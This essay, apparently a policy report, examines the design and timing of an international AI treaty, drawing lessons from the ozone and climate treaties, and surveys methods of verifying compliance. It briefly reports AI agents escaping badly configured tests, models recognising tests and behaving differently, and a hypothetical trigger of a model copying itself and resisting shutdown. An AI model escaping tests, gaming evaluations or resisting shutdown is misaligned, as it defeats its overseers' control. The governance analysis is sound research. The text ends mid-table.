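The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the layer. American consumers responded by more than halving their demand for aerosol sprays within a few years. In March 1985 states signed the Vienna Convention, which provided for research and information sharing but, like the later climate convention, set no limits. Two months later, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica disappeared each spring.

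States agreed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, only two and a half years after the Vienna Convention. It required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998. According to Sunstein, this target was a compromise between the United States, which had proposed a 95 per cent cut, and the European Community, which wanted only a freeze.

Members of the Montreal Protocol may not trade the restricted chemicals, or products that contain them, with countries outside the protocol. A country that stayed out would lose its main suppliers and many of its customers. Members originally meant to extend the ban to products made *using* the chemicals, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, but experts judged this not feasible.

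Developing countries could increase their CFC use for ten years before having to cut it, but they eventually had to meet the same limits as rich countries. From 1990, rich countries paid the extra costs through a Multilateral Fund. The fund began with $240 million and had received $2.27 billion by July 2007.

Members can also vote to speed up cuts in a chemical that the protocol already covers. If two-thirds of them agree, including majorities of both the developing and the industrialised countries, the change binds every member without a new round of ratification. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which each country has to ratify. By 1998 members had adjusted and amended the protocol seven times and turned the original 50 per cent cut in CFCs into a full phase-out. Kyoto took as long to reach the start of its first period.

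All 193 UN member states now belong to the Montreal Protocol, and they have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals it controls. In a 2022 assessment, UN-backed scientists expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. CFCs, which the protocol controls, are also greenhouse gases. Barrett cites an estimate that by 2008 the Montreal Protocol had reduced greenhouse gas emissions four times as much as the Kyoto Protocol aimed to.

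Members of the Montreal Protocol have also had to deal with cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years, although governments had declared that production was over. Researchers used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government raided factories, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. The protocol has no inspectors who could have entered those factories, but CFCs stay in the air for decades and anyone with the right instruments can measure them.

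### Why ozone went better

Barrett thinks a treaty on a shared danger must get countries to join, get them to comply, and require substantial changes, all at the same time. A treaty that improves on one of these often does worse on another. After the United States rejected Kyoto, for example, Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for carbon absorbed by their forests before they would ratify, so getting them to join meant that the protocol required less.

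The Montreal Protocol did all three, in Barrett's view, largely because of its trade ban. When only a few countries restrict a chemical, its manufacturers can move to countries that do not, which economists call leakage. The ban stopped this, so members had a selfish reason to apply it to outsiders. That made the threat believable, and by the time Barrett wrote, members had never needed to carry it out. Kyoto's members had no comparable threat. Barrett doubted that trade measures would work as well for the climate, because almost every product involves some emissions and the amount is hard to calculate. Harsh penalties could also set off a trade war.

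Sunstein gave more weight to what each treaty was worth to the United States. The figures below, in billions of dollars, are forecasts that American officials and economists made at the time.

| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | 3,575 | 12 |
| Costs to the United States | 21 | 325 |
| Net benefit if others take part | 3,554 | −313 |
| Net benefit if the United States acts alone | 1,352 | −325 |

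*Montreal figures are in 1985 dollars and Kyoto figures in 1990 dollars.*

On these forecasts, the United States had good reason to cut CFCs even if no other country did, mainly because the cuts would prevent millions of deaths from skin cancer. So it did not face the prisoner's dilemma. Kyoto looked like a bad bargain, partly because economists expected it to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. Sunstein acknowledged that the figures were rough and contentious, but he argued that governments act on the costs and benefits they perceive.

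Other experts objected when Sunstein's article appeared. Daniel Magraw criticised cost-benefit analysis as unreliable and thought governments might have other motives. Peter Orszag and Terry Dinan suggested that the United States might be more willing to cut emissions as insurance against catastrophe. A forecast of average damage tends to understate the value of such insurance.

Barrett's and Sunstein's explanations overlap more than they conflict. Barrett agreed that conditions for the ozone treaty were "unusually favourable". The damage was large, the costs were modest, and the companies that made CFCs were best placed to sell the replacements. Sunstein's account better explains why the United States led the ozone effort and abandoned the climate one. But it does not explain why countries that used few CFCs, and wanted to use more, agreed to give them up. China joined in 1991 and India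 in 1992, after rich countries had agreed to pay. These countries probably joined because of the treaty's design.

Costs can also change during negotiations. American companies became less hostile to CFC limits in 1986, apparently because they had made progress on substitutes. The prospect of regulation gave them a reason to look for substitutes, and each tightening of the protocol enlarged the market for these products.

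### What a scientific panel can do

In its final report, the UN advisory body calls the IPCC a useful model for AI and describes a shared scientific understanding as "necessary to trigger a commonly accepted policy response". It credits the panel's reports with making cooperation easier and steering the yearly climate conferences towards concrete policies.

The dates partly support this. The first IPCC report came two years before the climate convention, and the second came two years before Kyoto. But as scientists became much more certain about the danger between 1990 and 2015, the treaties went from no limits to binding limits and then to voluntary pledges. If better evidence of danger were enough to produce stronger powers, as the escalation argument can seem to assume, the Paris Agreement would have had a tougher enforcement branch than Kyoto.

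The ozone case also casts doubt on whether scientific consensus is necessary for a treaty. When states signed the Montreal Protocol, scientists had not yet settled whether CFCs caused the ozone losses over Antarctica, but negotiators could see that waiting was risky and that cuts would be cheap. Scientific panels later helped them choose which chemicals to restrict next and how quickly. A panel is probably most useful to governments that have already decided to act and need to know what to do.

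The IPCC also depends on the governments it advises. In October 2026 they failed for the sixth time to agree when to publish its next set of reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Most of the dispute is over whether the reports should be ready for the 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among those that want some of them to come later. Governments could not agree on a budget either, leaving the panel with a "serious funding crisis".

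The UN's AI panel is less exposed to a dispute over dates, because the General Assembly requires it to report every year. It could still run short of money or lose the cooperation of an important country. Microsoft's 2024 collection treats building scientific consensus and managing severe risks as separate functions of international governance. The IPCC is a model for the first but is little help in designing a body for the second.

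### Which one AI resembles

| | Ozone | Climate | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who causes the danger | A small number of chemical companies | Almost every industry | A few companies, mostly in the United States and China |
| Substitutes | Replacements from the same companies | Cheap for much electricity, harder elsewhere | None for the most capable models |
| Benefit to a country that acts alone | Large | Small | Large for accidents at home, small for foreign models |
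| Leverage over outsiders | Trade in the chemicals | Little that is easy to apply | Trade in advanced chips |

AI resembles the climate problem most in how much companies and governments must give up to show restraint. A company that stops making CFCs can sell another refrigerant, but one that holds back its best AI model has nothing as good to sell and may lose customers to a competitor. Governments also value AI for military and economic reasons that never applied to CFCs. Countries would gain a lot by leaving a strict agreement, and Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol shows that a penalty achieves little when a country can leave before it applies.

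In other respects AI is closer to ozone. There are few frontier developers, and they depend on specialised chips that only a handful of companies can make. A treaty could therefore ban the sale of these chips to countries that stay out. Montreal's history also suggests that trade restrictions should cover chips but not products made using AI. Customs officers can recognise a chip, as they could a refrigerator that contained CFCs, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a foreign company had used a forbidden model to design a car or write software. Trager and colleagues propose refusing products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, which would run into the problem that defeated the wider ozone ban.

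A chip ban would put little pressure on the United States, however, because American companies design most of the advanced chips. The United States would have to see the agreement as in its own interest, as it did with ozone. Its preferences can change. It pushed for deep cuts in CFCs while Europe urged caution, but on climate those positions were reversed. If American officials came to believe that their own companies' models were more likely to harm Americans than to protect them from rivals, restraint would benefit the United States even if China did not join, which would make the case more like the Montreal Protocol. The intrusions into American government websites in 2026 are only weak evidence for that belief.

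The scope of an AI treaty would also affect whether it resembles Kyoto or Montreal. Barrett blamed part of Kyoto's failure on its attempt to cover six greenhouse gases and all sectors in one agreement, which left it only as enforceable as its weakest part. He recommended separate agreements for individual gases and industries, each with its own means of enforcement. In 2024 he and his co-authors were still calling for narrow, binding deals on the Montreal model, according to Project Syndicate's *Scott Barrett*. A treaty covering all of AI would be at least as broad as Kyoto. One that covered only the largest training runs, and that members enforced through their control of the chips, would have a better chance of working like Montreal, but it would leave fraud, surveillance and most other harms to other rules.

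## Whether to wait for the danger or build the body first

Even a narrow treaty on the largest training runs would take time to negotiate, so governments have to decide when to start. Step 6 of the escalation argument assumes governments can wait for a convincing warning and still have a working agency before serious harm occurs.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, governments can steer it easily, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote him as writing that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". By then companies have invested, customers have changed their habits, and both resist new rules.

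Collingridge still thought control was possible, and he advised governments to keep several technical options open and to prefer decisions they could later correct. An AI treaty could follow this advice with rules that lapse unless states renew them, or with limits that a committee can change without new ratification.

The record is also better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews about 40 years of environmental and safety regulation in rich democracies. Rules usually came late. Countries cleaned up car emissions, for example, but only after millions of dirty cars were on the road. Collingridge thought nuclear power showed his dilemma most clearly, yet it has killed far fewer people than its critics feared. The article puts Chernobyl's toll at roughly 35 early deaths and 4,000 projected deaths from cancer, and projected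 radiation deaths from Three Mile Island and Fukushima at about zero. It attributes this good record partly to several layers of protection at each plant, and partly to the small number of plants and the competence of their operators.

Frontier AI also has few sites and skilled operators, which is a reason for some optimism. But an AI model, unlike a reactor, can be copied onto a hard drive. The article places diffuse, loosely defined technologies among the hardest to manage, and general-purpose AI fits that description. It also warns that late regulation succeeds only when the damage is gradual and reversible. A government can clean up a river after 20 years of pollution, but it may be unable to undo the damage from an AI system that nobody can shut down.

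### What states gain and lose by waiting

The best reason to wait is that states would know more. In 2026 they learned that AI agents can escape badly configured tests and that monitoring is becoming harder, and a treaty drafted in 2023 would not have dealt well with either problem. States may also have no choice but to wait, because governments have rarely accepted strong inspection without a shock.

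Rules set early can also become outdated. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, if states left a limit on training computation unchanged for four years, developers could then stay within it and build models that would have needed 81 times as much computation when the limit was set.

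The same estimate is also an argument against waiting. Suppose a developer today needs 10,000 chips to train a dangerous model in a few months. If progress continued at the estimated rate, about 120 chips would be enough in four years. Inspectors would then have to watch thousands of small sites instead of a few large ones.

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), another of its publications, explains that MIRI was founded in 2000 to do technical research on AI safety and turned towards policy in 2023, out of concern that advanced AI could kill everyone. Scher and colleagues give three more reasons to act early:

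- Nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, so states that wait for the last safe moment may miss it.
- Before a dangerous model exists, governments only need to control training. Afterwards they also have to control who runs it, which requires much more intrusive checks.
- Large secret government data centres probably did not exist in 2025, but states may build them once they understand what advanced AI is worth.

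The first two reasons seem stronger than the third, since it is hard for outsiders to tell whether secret sites exist. Together they suggest that delay makes an agency's job harder and leaves less time to do it.

There is evidence that interests have already hardened, as Collingridge would have expected. On 26 September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that it was too late to call for a halt to AI development. He blamed the rivalry between the superpowers and the financial incentives of companies that already have frontier models (Garekar 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Yet in the same week Singapore joined Norway and Finland's call for binding international oversight of frontier models. So opposition to a halt and support for oversight are growing at the same time.

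Waiting for a shock may not produce better rules. Governments that negotiate in a panic have little time to use what they have learned, and they may be stuck with the result for decades because treaties are hard to amend. Governments could avoid this by studying the problem and drafting rules before a crisis, while leaving the most uncertain details open.

### An illustration of the timing

A simple calculation shows how much preparation could matter. Suppose that the time between a clear warning and serious harm follows an exponential distribution with a mean of two years. In this distribution, the risk of the harm starting next month is always the same, however long people have already waited. The probability that it takes more than t years is

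P(T > t) = e^(−t/2).

If states need four years after the warning to build an agency, the probability that it is ready in time is e^(−2), about 14 per cent. If they have prepared it in advance and need only one more year, the probability is e^(−0.5), about 61 per cent.

These inputs are not forecasts. Nobody knows the average gap between warning and harm, or whether there would be a clear warning at all. The advantage of preparation depends heavily on the gap:

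| Average time from warning to harm | Ready in time if building takes four years | Ready in time if building takes one year | Gain from preparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | under 1% | 14% | 14 points |
| 2 years | 14% | 61% | 47 points |
| 5 years | 45% | 82% | 37 points |
| 10 years | 67% | 90% | 23 points |

Preparation helps most when the average gap between warning and harm is a little over two years, so the first example is close to the one that most favours starting early. If harm usually follows within months, even the prepared agency is mostly too late, so it would have to be working before the warning. If the gap is usually a decade, states that wait still have a good chance of acting in time.

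Governments may also argue over whether the warning is real. If they argue for a year before acting, the chances in the two-year case fall to 8 per cent for the unprepared agency and 37 per cent for the prepared one.

A late agency is also harder to justify. In the earlier example, an agency that cost 1 and prevented a fifth of a disaster costing 100 was worth having if the probability of disaster was above 5 per cent, assuming the agency was ready in time. If it has only a 14 per cent chance of being ready, the probability of disaster has to be above 37 per cent. With a 61 per cent chance, the threshold is about 8 per cent. But states have to pay for preparation even if no warning ever comes.

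### Whether four years is realistic

Ratification alone can take up much of the four years. Based on the dates in Villalobos and Maas's *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the conventions on climate, biodiversity and tobacco each took 19 to 22 months to go from agreed text to entry into force. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer took three and a half years.

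Negotiations can last longer still. The United States and the Soviet Union talked on and off for nine years before signing START I in 1991. Protocols to framework conventions have often been slow too. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force 11 years after the climate convention, and the two main biodiversity protocols entered into force 10 and 21 years after the biodiversity convention. The exception is the Montreal Protocol, which entered into force only about four months after its parent convention.

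Four years therefore looks optimistic for a detailed treaty that states begin after the warning. If the treaty took 11 years, as Kyoto did, the chance of being ready in the two-year example would be below 0.5 per cent. Frightened governments might move much faster, but fear would not remove the disagreements that slowed the older treaties.

Even a treaty drafted in advance would not meet the one-year figure, because the fastest of these ratifications took 19 months. States would have to ratify the treaty before the warning and leave only the final steps for afterwards. Step 6 is probably false if "act" means starting a treaty from nothing, unless the warning comes many years before the harm. It is more plausible if states have already done most of the work.

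### A framework convention with protocols ready

A framework convention for AI is one way to do that work early. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, think this may be the most practical option, given rivalry between states and uncertainty about what AI will be able to do. It might also keep AI law from splitting into one treaty led by the United States and another led by China.

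They acknowledge that a government may do only the minimum that a vague treaty requires and treat that as enough. They also cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that states choose framework conventions when they are already deadlocked, so the protocols are likely to be difficult to negotiate too. An AI convention could end up holding meetings without doing any real work.

One proposal is a hybrid convention. States would write detailed duties, including some prohibitions, into the main treaty wherever they already agree, and an international institution would check compliance from the start. The treaty would also list protocols members must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. Members that kept the rules could get better access to markets or to the benefits of AI.

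Deadlines would help, but governments required to negotiate don't have to agree, and they can meet for years without settling anything. States also tend to agree more readily on general phrases such as "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI than on the specific limits inspectors would need. The hybrid would work best if states attached at least one complete protocol to the convention when they signed it.

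Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a discussion paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, propose something close to this. They want states to adopt a broad convention quickly, together with an early protocol on catastrophic risks that a core group could join first. The protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers:

| Assessed risk to global safety | What the protocol would require |
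|---|---|
| Negligible | No shared international restrictions |
| Manageable | A licence, under common standards that national regulators could apply |
| Tolerable | Development and use only in a joint international laboratory |
| Unacceptable | No development until better safety measures exist |

The restrictions would tighten or loosen as the evidence changed. If AI progressed slowly and researchers learned to control it, national rules would cover most systems. If it progressed quickly and nobody could control it, many of the most advanced systems would move to the joint laboratory or be off limits. Cass-Beggs and colleagues argue that planning for both cases makes governments less likely to respond to a sudden crisis with badly designed rules.

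The tiers need a reliable way to measure risk, and in 2024 the science of measuring it was still immature. Cass-Beggs and colleagues therefore propose that regulators use the most cautious estimate within a reasonable range. That protects against missed dangers, but it would also move many harmless systems into the stricter tiers, giving the companies that built them good reason to lobby against the whole scheme. States would also have to set up many of the institutions, including the laboratory and an agency, before they knew which case they were in.

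Singapore has brought the idea into official debate. Balakrishnan asked the General Assembly to explore all options, including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He also thought AI might need an institution with some functions of the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards for global networks. He did not say what the convention would require or whether inspectors would enforce it.

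### Triggers and trained inspectors

Agreeing on a trigger in advance could reduce the time governments spend arguing about a warning. For example, a treaty might give inspectors access to every large data centre within 30 days if two independent laboratories found that a model could copy itself to outside computers and resist shutdown. States would debate the principle before any warning came, and the laboratories would only have to decide whether a model had met the test.

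The CIGI tiers do some of this for individual systems, since each level of risk has a set consequence. A trigger for the agency itself would go further by activating powers that governments had agreed to but not yet allowed anyone to use. The condition would have to be narrow enough to test, unlike "signs of superintelligence," which would leave a new committee to argue over whether it had been met.

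States could also train inspectors before giving them any powers. The inspectors could practise at data centres whose owners volunteered, learn which records are useful, and find out how to protect trade secrets. This would cost little compared with a full agency, and it would be useful even if the trigger never came, because national regulators need the same skills. Experienced evaluators were scarce in 2023, so a new agency might otherwise have to wait for staff. But inspectors who had practised only at willing companies would have little experience of companies that hide things, and they would still need the legal power to enter a site whose owner refused.

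If a state changed its mind after agreeing to a trigger, the trigger would bind it only in law, and only while it remained in the treaty. The state could deny that the condition had been met, refuse to let inspectors in, or leave. UN sanctions on Iran returned in 2025 through a process much like a trigger, which no state could veto, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result.

Exit clauses make leaving fairly easy. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice. In the two-year example, a state that gave 90 days' notice on the day of the warning would be free of its obligations before the harm began in about 88 per cent of cases. Requiring a year's notice would reduce that to 61 per cent.

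MIRI's draft treaty tries to close this gap. In the version that If Anyone Builds It published as *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a state would have to give 12 months' notice to withdraw and spend that time handing over or disabling its large groups of AI chips. The draft acknowledges that barriers to withdrawal are hard to build, and that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suggests physical alternatives, such as chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences, or switches that let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's data centres.

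Physical controls like these could bind a government that no longer wanted to comply, because they would work without its continued consent. For the same reason, governments would be reluctant to accept them. A country that relied on AI for its hospitals and army would be giving a rival the power to switch that AI off.

### The case for acting now

Scher and colleagues at MIRI go beyond preparation and propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. No one could keep more computing power outside monitored sites than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The agreement would also restrict research that made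 AI more capable in general, but allow specialised uses such as self-driving cars.

The argument for building the body before anyone is sure of the danger rests on how much could be lost. Scher and colleagues think the current path is likely to end badly, but they argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough reason to act, because governments impose strict rules on nuclear plants and other industries for much smaller risks. They would accept a high chance of acting unnecessarily, because an agreement that comes too late to prevent extinction has no value.

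MIRI concedes that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign its proposed agreement. It therefore offers a staged version as well, which begins with transparency and confidence-building and gets stricter as support grows. The UN advisory body argued for escalation too, but because it wanted to wait for evidence of greater danger. MIRI thinks the evidence is already sufficient and would take small steps only because governments will not yet take large ones. In the annotated draft, MIRI advises against starting with smaller steps because the situation may not get much clearer before it is too late.

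The 10 per cent figure is open to challenge. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents put the chance lower, and all of them were judging something nobody has observed. A lower probability would not make the danger negligible, but it would make a halt lasting decades harder to justify, since people would go without medicines and other discoveries that AI might have produced. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, along with the burden on industry, the loss of America's lead and some risk that governments would misuse the new controls.

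A more serious problem is the use of force. If sanctions failed, the draft would let members sabotage AI projects or bomb data centres, including those of countries that never joined. Only members would have promised not to treat such attacks as aggression. If a country outside the agreement had nuclear weapons, a mistaken belief about what was inside one of its data centres could start a war. The draft would make force a last resort and have the agency's council review each attack, but in an emergency the review might not happen until after the attack.

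The treaty would also be hard to correct. A majority of the council could change its technical limits, and the agency's head could do so alone for 30 days in an emergency, but changing its main purposes would require every member's consent. If AI turned out to be much safer than MIRI expects, a single government that benefited from the ban could keep it in place. MIRI would reply that too much caution delays progress, while too little may cause permanent harm. That is a good reason to make the rules hard to weaken quickly, but a weaker reason to give every country a permanent veto.

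Scher and colleagues thought MIRI's proposed treaty would be sufficient if states adopted it soon, but warned that stricter controls would be needed once AI could automate much of AI research. No state has adopted the treaty, and OpenAI's agents now complete many short research tasks. The treaty is therefore less likely to be enough, although MIRI's warning about delay is more convincing.

Other calls for early action do not depend on a halt. On 16 September 2026, Harold Hongju Koh and Beatrice Walton argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that warnings from the heads of technology companies demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Koh is a professor at Yale and was the US State Department's chief lawyer from 2009 to 2013, and Walton is a visiting lecturer in law there. The next day, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet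 Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, made a similar appeal in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*. They pointed out that states had governed global dangers before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases.

Company leaders know more than most people about what their models can do, so their warnings deserve attention. But they gain from making their products sound powerful, and large companies can afford regulation more easily than small rivals. Their statements give governments good reason to demand test results, but less reason to choose a particular treaty.

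Legal work can begin without a treaty. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Koh and other experts formed the Oxford Process because official talks on the law of cyber operations had stalled. They published statements on how existing international law applies to attacks on hospitals, elections and infrastructure, each signed by more than 100 leaders in the field. According to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*, the group also plans to address AI. A statement on AI could help governments agree on whether a state must warn its neighbours when an AI agent escapes from a company on its territory, but it would not give anyone the right to inspect the company.

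## Whether compliance with AI rules could be checked

A right to inspect AI companies is useful only if inspectors can tell who is breaking the rules. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published in November, the legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) argued that states can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. A day earlier, in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they had concluded that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. That conclusion depends on verification, because a government that can't detect a rival's cheating has little reason to hold back its own companies.

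In a working paper for the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, listed four things that inspectors would have to establish:

- The company really trained or ran the models it declared.
- Those models, and the data and code behind them, obey the rules.
- The company's known data centres did no other large jobs.
- Nobody has a large set of chips that inspectors don't know about.

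A government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these checks, so three excellent ones are of little use if the fourth is poor.

### Chips and their sales

Chips are the easiest part of AI to count because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposed controls at every stage from chip-making equipment to finished models.

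A global register, still only a proposal, could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre. Trager and colleagues suggested exploring the idea. Inspectors would need sales records and occasional visits to check serial numbers. They would learn who owned the chips and where they were, but not what the chips were computing or for whom. A company can also use chips in another country over the internet. The US Commerce Department issued an interim export-control rule on such remote access by Chinese companies on 16 November 2026, according to CNAS.

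The register would also be incomplete at first, because millions of chips are already in use. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million, or 5 per cent of the total. That would still be enough to fill ten data centres with 100,000 chips each.

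### Large data centres

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, had about 946 megawatts of computing equipment. A site that size is easy to see from space. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Their figure comes from a single study, in which software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images and missed every one below. Intelligence agencies may do better. But if a government concealed a site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice, although 100,000 would be difficult to hide.

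Analysts already use satellite images to find data centres, and they need nobody's permission to do so. Electricity records can help confirm a finding, but utilities have to provide them, and cryptocurrency mines and some factories use power around the clock as data centres do. Screening for small sites would produce many false alarms. There may be as many as 30,000 data centres above a tenth of a megawatt, so if a screening method wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, inspectors would visit up to 300 sites needlessly.

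The importance of the blind spot below 10 megawatts depends on the limit that states set. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training runs above a fixed number of operations, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. The table shows how long sites of different sizes would take to reach such limits if each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's maximum.

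| Limit (operations) | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | 8 years | 10 months | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

The smallest site that satellites can reliably detect would need about eight years to exceed a limit of 10²⁷, but only three days to exceed MIRI's limit of 10²⁴. States that want a low limit therefore have to rely mostly on tracking the chips.

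### Training runs

Inspectors would have to follow the training run to find out what the chips are computing. At regular intervals, the company would record a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its model, data and software. The code reveals nothing about the originals, but it stops matching if anyone changes them. Inspectors would later choose parts of the run at random and repeat them on computers that both sides trusted. Power meters and devices on the network cables would help show whether the declared work accounted for everything the chips had done. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a conference paper, covers one part of this process, recording the data that enters and leaves a group of chips.

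Random checks are good at catching large lies. If a company falsified a share f of the run and inspectors repeated n parts, the chance that they would pick at least one false part is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a twentieth of the run is false, 60 checks have about a 95 per cent chance of detecting it, but the chance falls to 45 per cent if only a hundredth is false. Inspectors could confirm roughly how much compute and which data went into a model, but they might miss a small forbidden addition. They also wouldn't learn whether the model was safe. This method is among the most intrusive because it involves a company's code, data and models, and in 2026 it was still at the research stage.

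### Tests of finished models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) already tests finished models, with the companies' consent. If a tester gets a model to carry out a cyberattack, that proves the model can do it, but a failed attempt proves much less, because a more skilled tester might succeed or the model might have recognised the test and behaved differently. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI assurance, argues that tests of behaviour cannot verify the safety claims that governance now requires. The argument is convincing for claims that a model will never do something, but tests can still reveal dangers that would justify stopping a release.

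Testers also see only the models that a company gives them. They can buy access to a public product without learning any secrets, but they learn nothing that way about models the company uses internally. Thorough testing can require access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which are a company's most valuable secret. AISI has piloted a partial solution with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined called "confidential computing", in which a chip's security features let an outsider run agreed tests on a model without being able to copy it. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could defeat current versions of this technology.

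### Company records and employees

Companies keep records of what they train and what their own tests find. The European Union's AI Act requires them to report serious incidents, and the European Commission alone enforces the rules for AI models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out that the legal definition of a serious incident was written for finished AI systems, so a company might not have to report an incident that caused no physical damage. The Commission's guidelines partly close this gap by counting serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents.

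The United States has less in place to check compliance. Görgen notes that under the White House accord, no public authority receives the auditors' reports. ARI's August proposal, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), would require developers to report confidentially to the federal government every quarter on how far they had automated AI research and how people oversaw it, and to report important changes within four business days.

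Records can reveal plans, budgets and worrying test results that satellites would not show, but a dishonest company can leave things out. Auditors with wide access would make that harder. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies instead of waiting for futuristic technology. This would probably work well for known companies, but it would be very intrusive and would do little to find a secret state project.

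Employees might expose such a project. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple enough to use now, and *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy recommendations, calls for laws to protect employees who report risks to public safety or national security. The formula for random checks can give a rough estimate of the chance of exposure, with f as the chance that any one person reports the project and n as the number who know about it. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent when 200 people know and 18 per cent when 20 do.

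Employees don't decide independently whether to report violations, and a government can choose loyal staff and threaten the rest. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme set up in 1973, had tens of thousands of employees, yet it ran for about 16 years before the first defector reached Britain. An AI agency that received no reports therefore could not conclude that no violations had occurred.

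### Belfield's proposal

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposed combining several of these checks in a single institution. This International AI Agency would set standards, monitor compliance and help more countries benefit from AI. It would check companies and data centres itself, whereas the organisation that Trager and colleagues designed would certify national regulators.

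The agency would grow in stages. National regulators would first require companies to give notice of very large training runs, and AI safety institutes would agree on common tests. Monitoring would start with the easiest task, checking whether companies had published the documents they had promised. Auditors would then try monitoring chips remotely by sending a coded challenge to chips chosen at random. If a chip doesn't respond in time, it may be in use for an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. Finally, inspectors would visit data centres to check that nobody had tampered with the chips.

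States would join to get chips, because a separate Secure Chips Agreement would allow only countries with approved regulation to import the most advanced ones. Belfield pointed out that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each type of equipment on the nuclear export control lists has between six and 59 manufacturers.

The plan assumes that better AI will keep requiring much more compute, so that only five to ten companies need watching. Belfield conceded that the plan would make much less sense if algorithms improved greatly or developers could spread training across many sites. So far the largest data centres have kept growing, as he expected. But President Trump revoked the US order on reporting large training runs in January 2025, and in September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to withhold new models from AISI. Belfield acknowledged,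 however, that the whole structure might take years or decades to build.

### How close the methods are to use

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, called trusted verification potentially one of the most important ways to reduce the risks of frontier AI. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) has the most systematic estimates of how ready verification is. It rates readiness for several kinds of agreement, both in July 2025 and after five years of serious effort.

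| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
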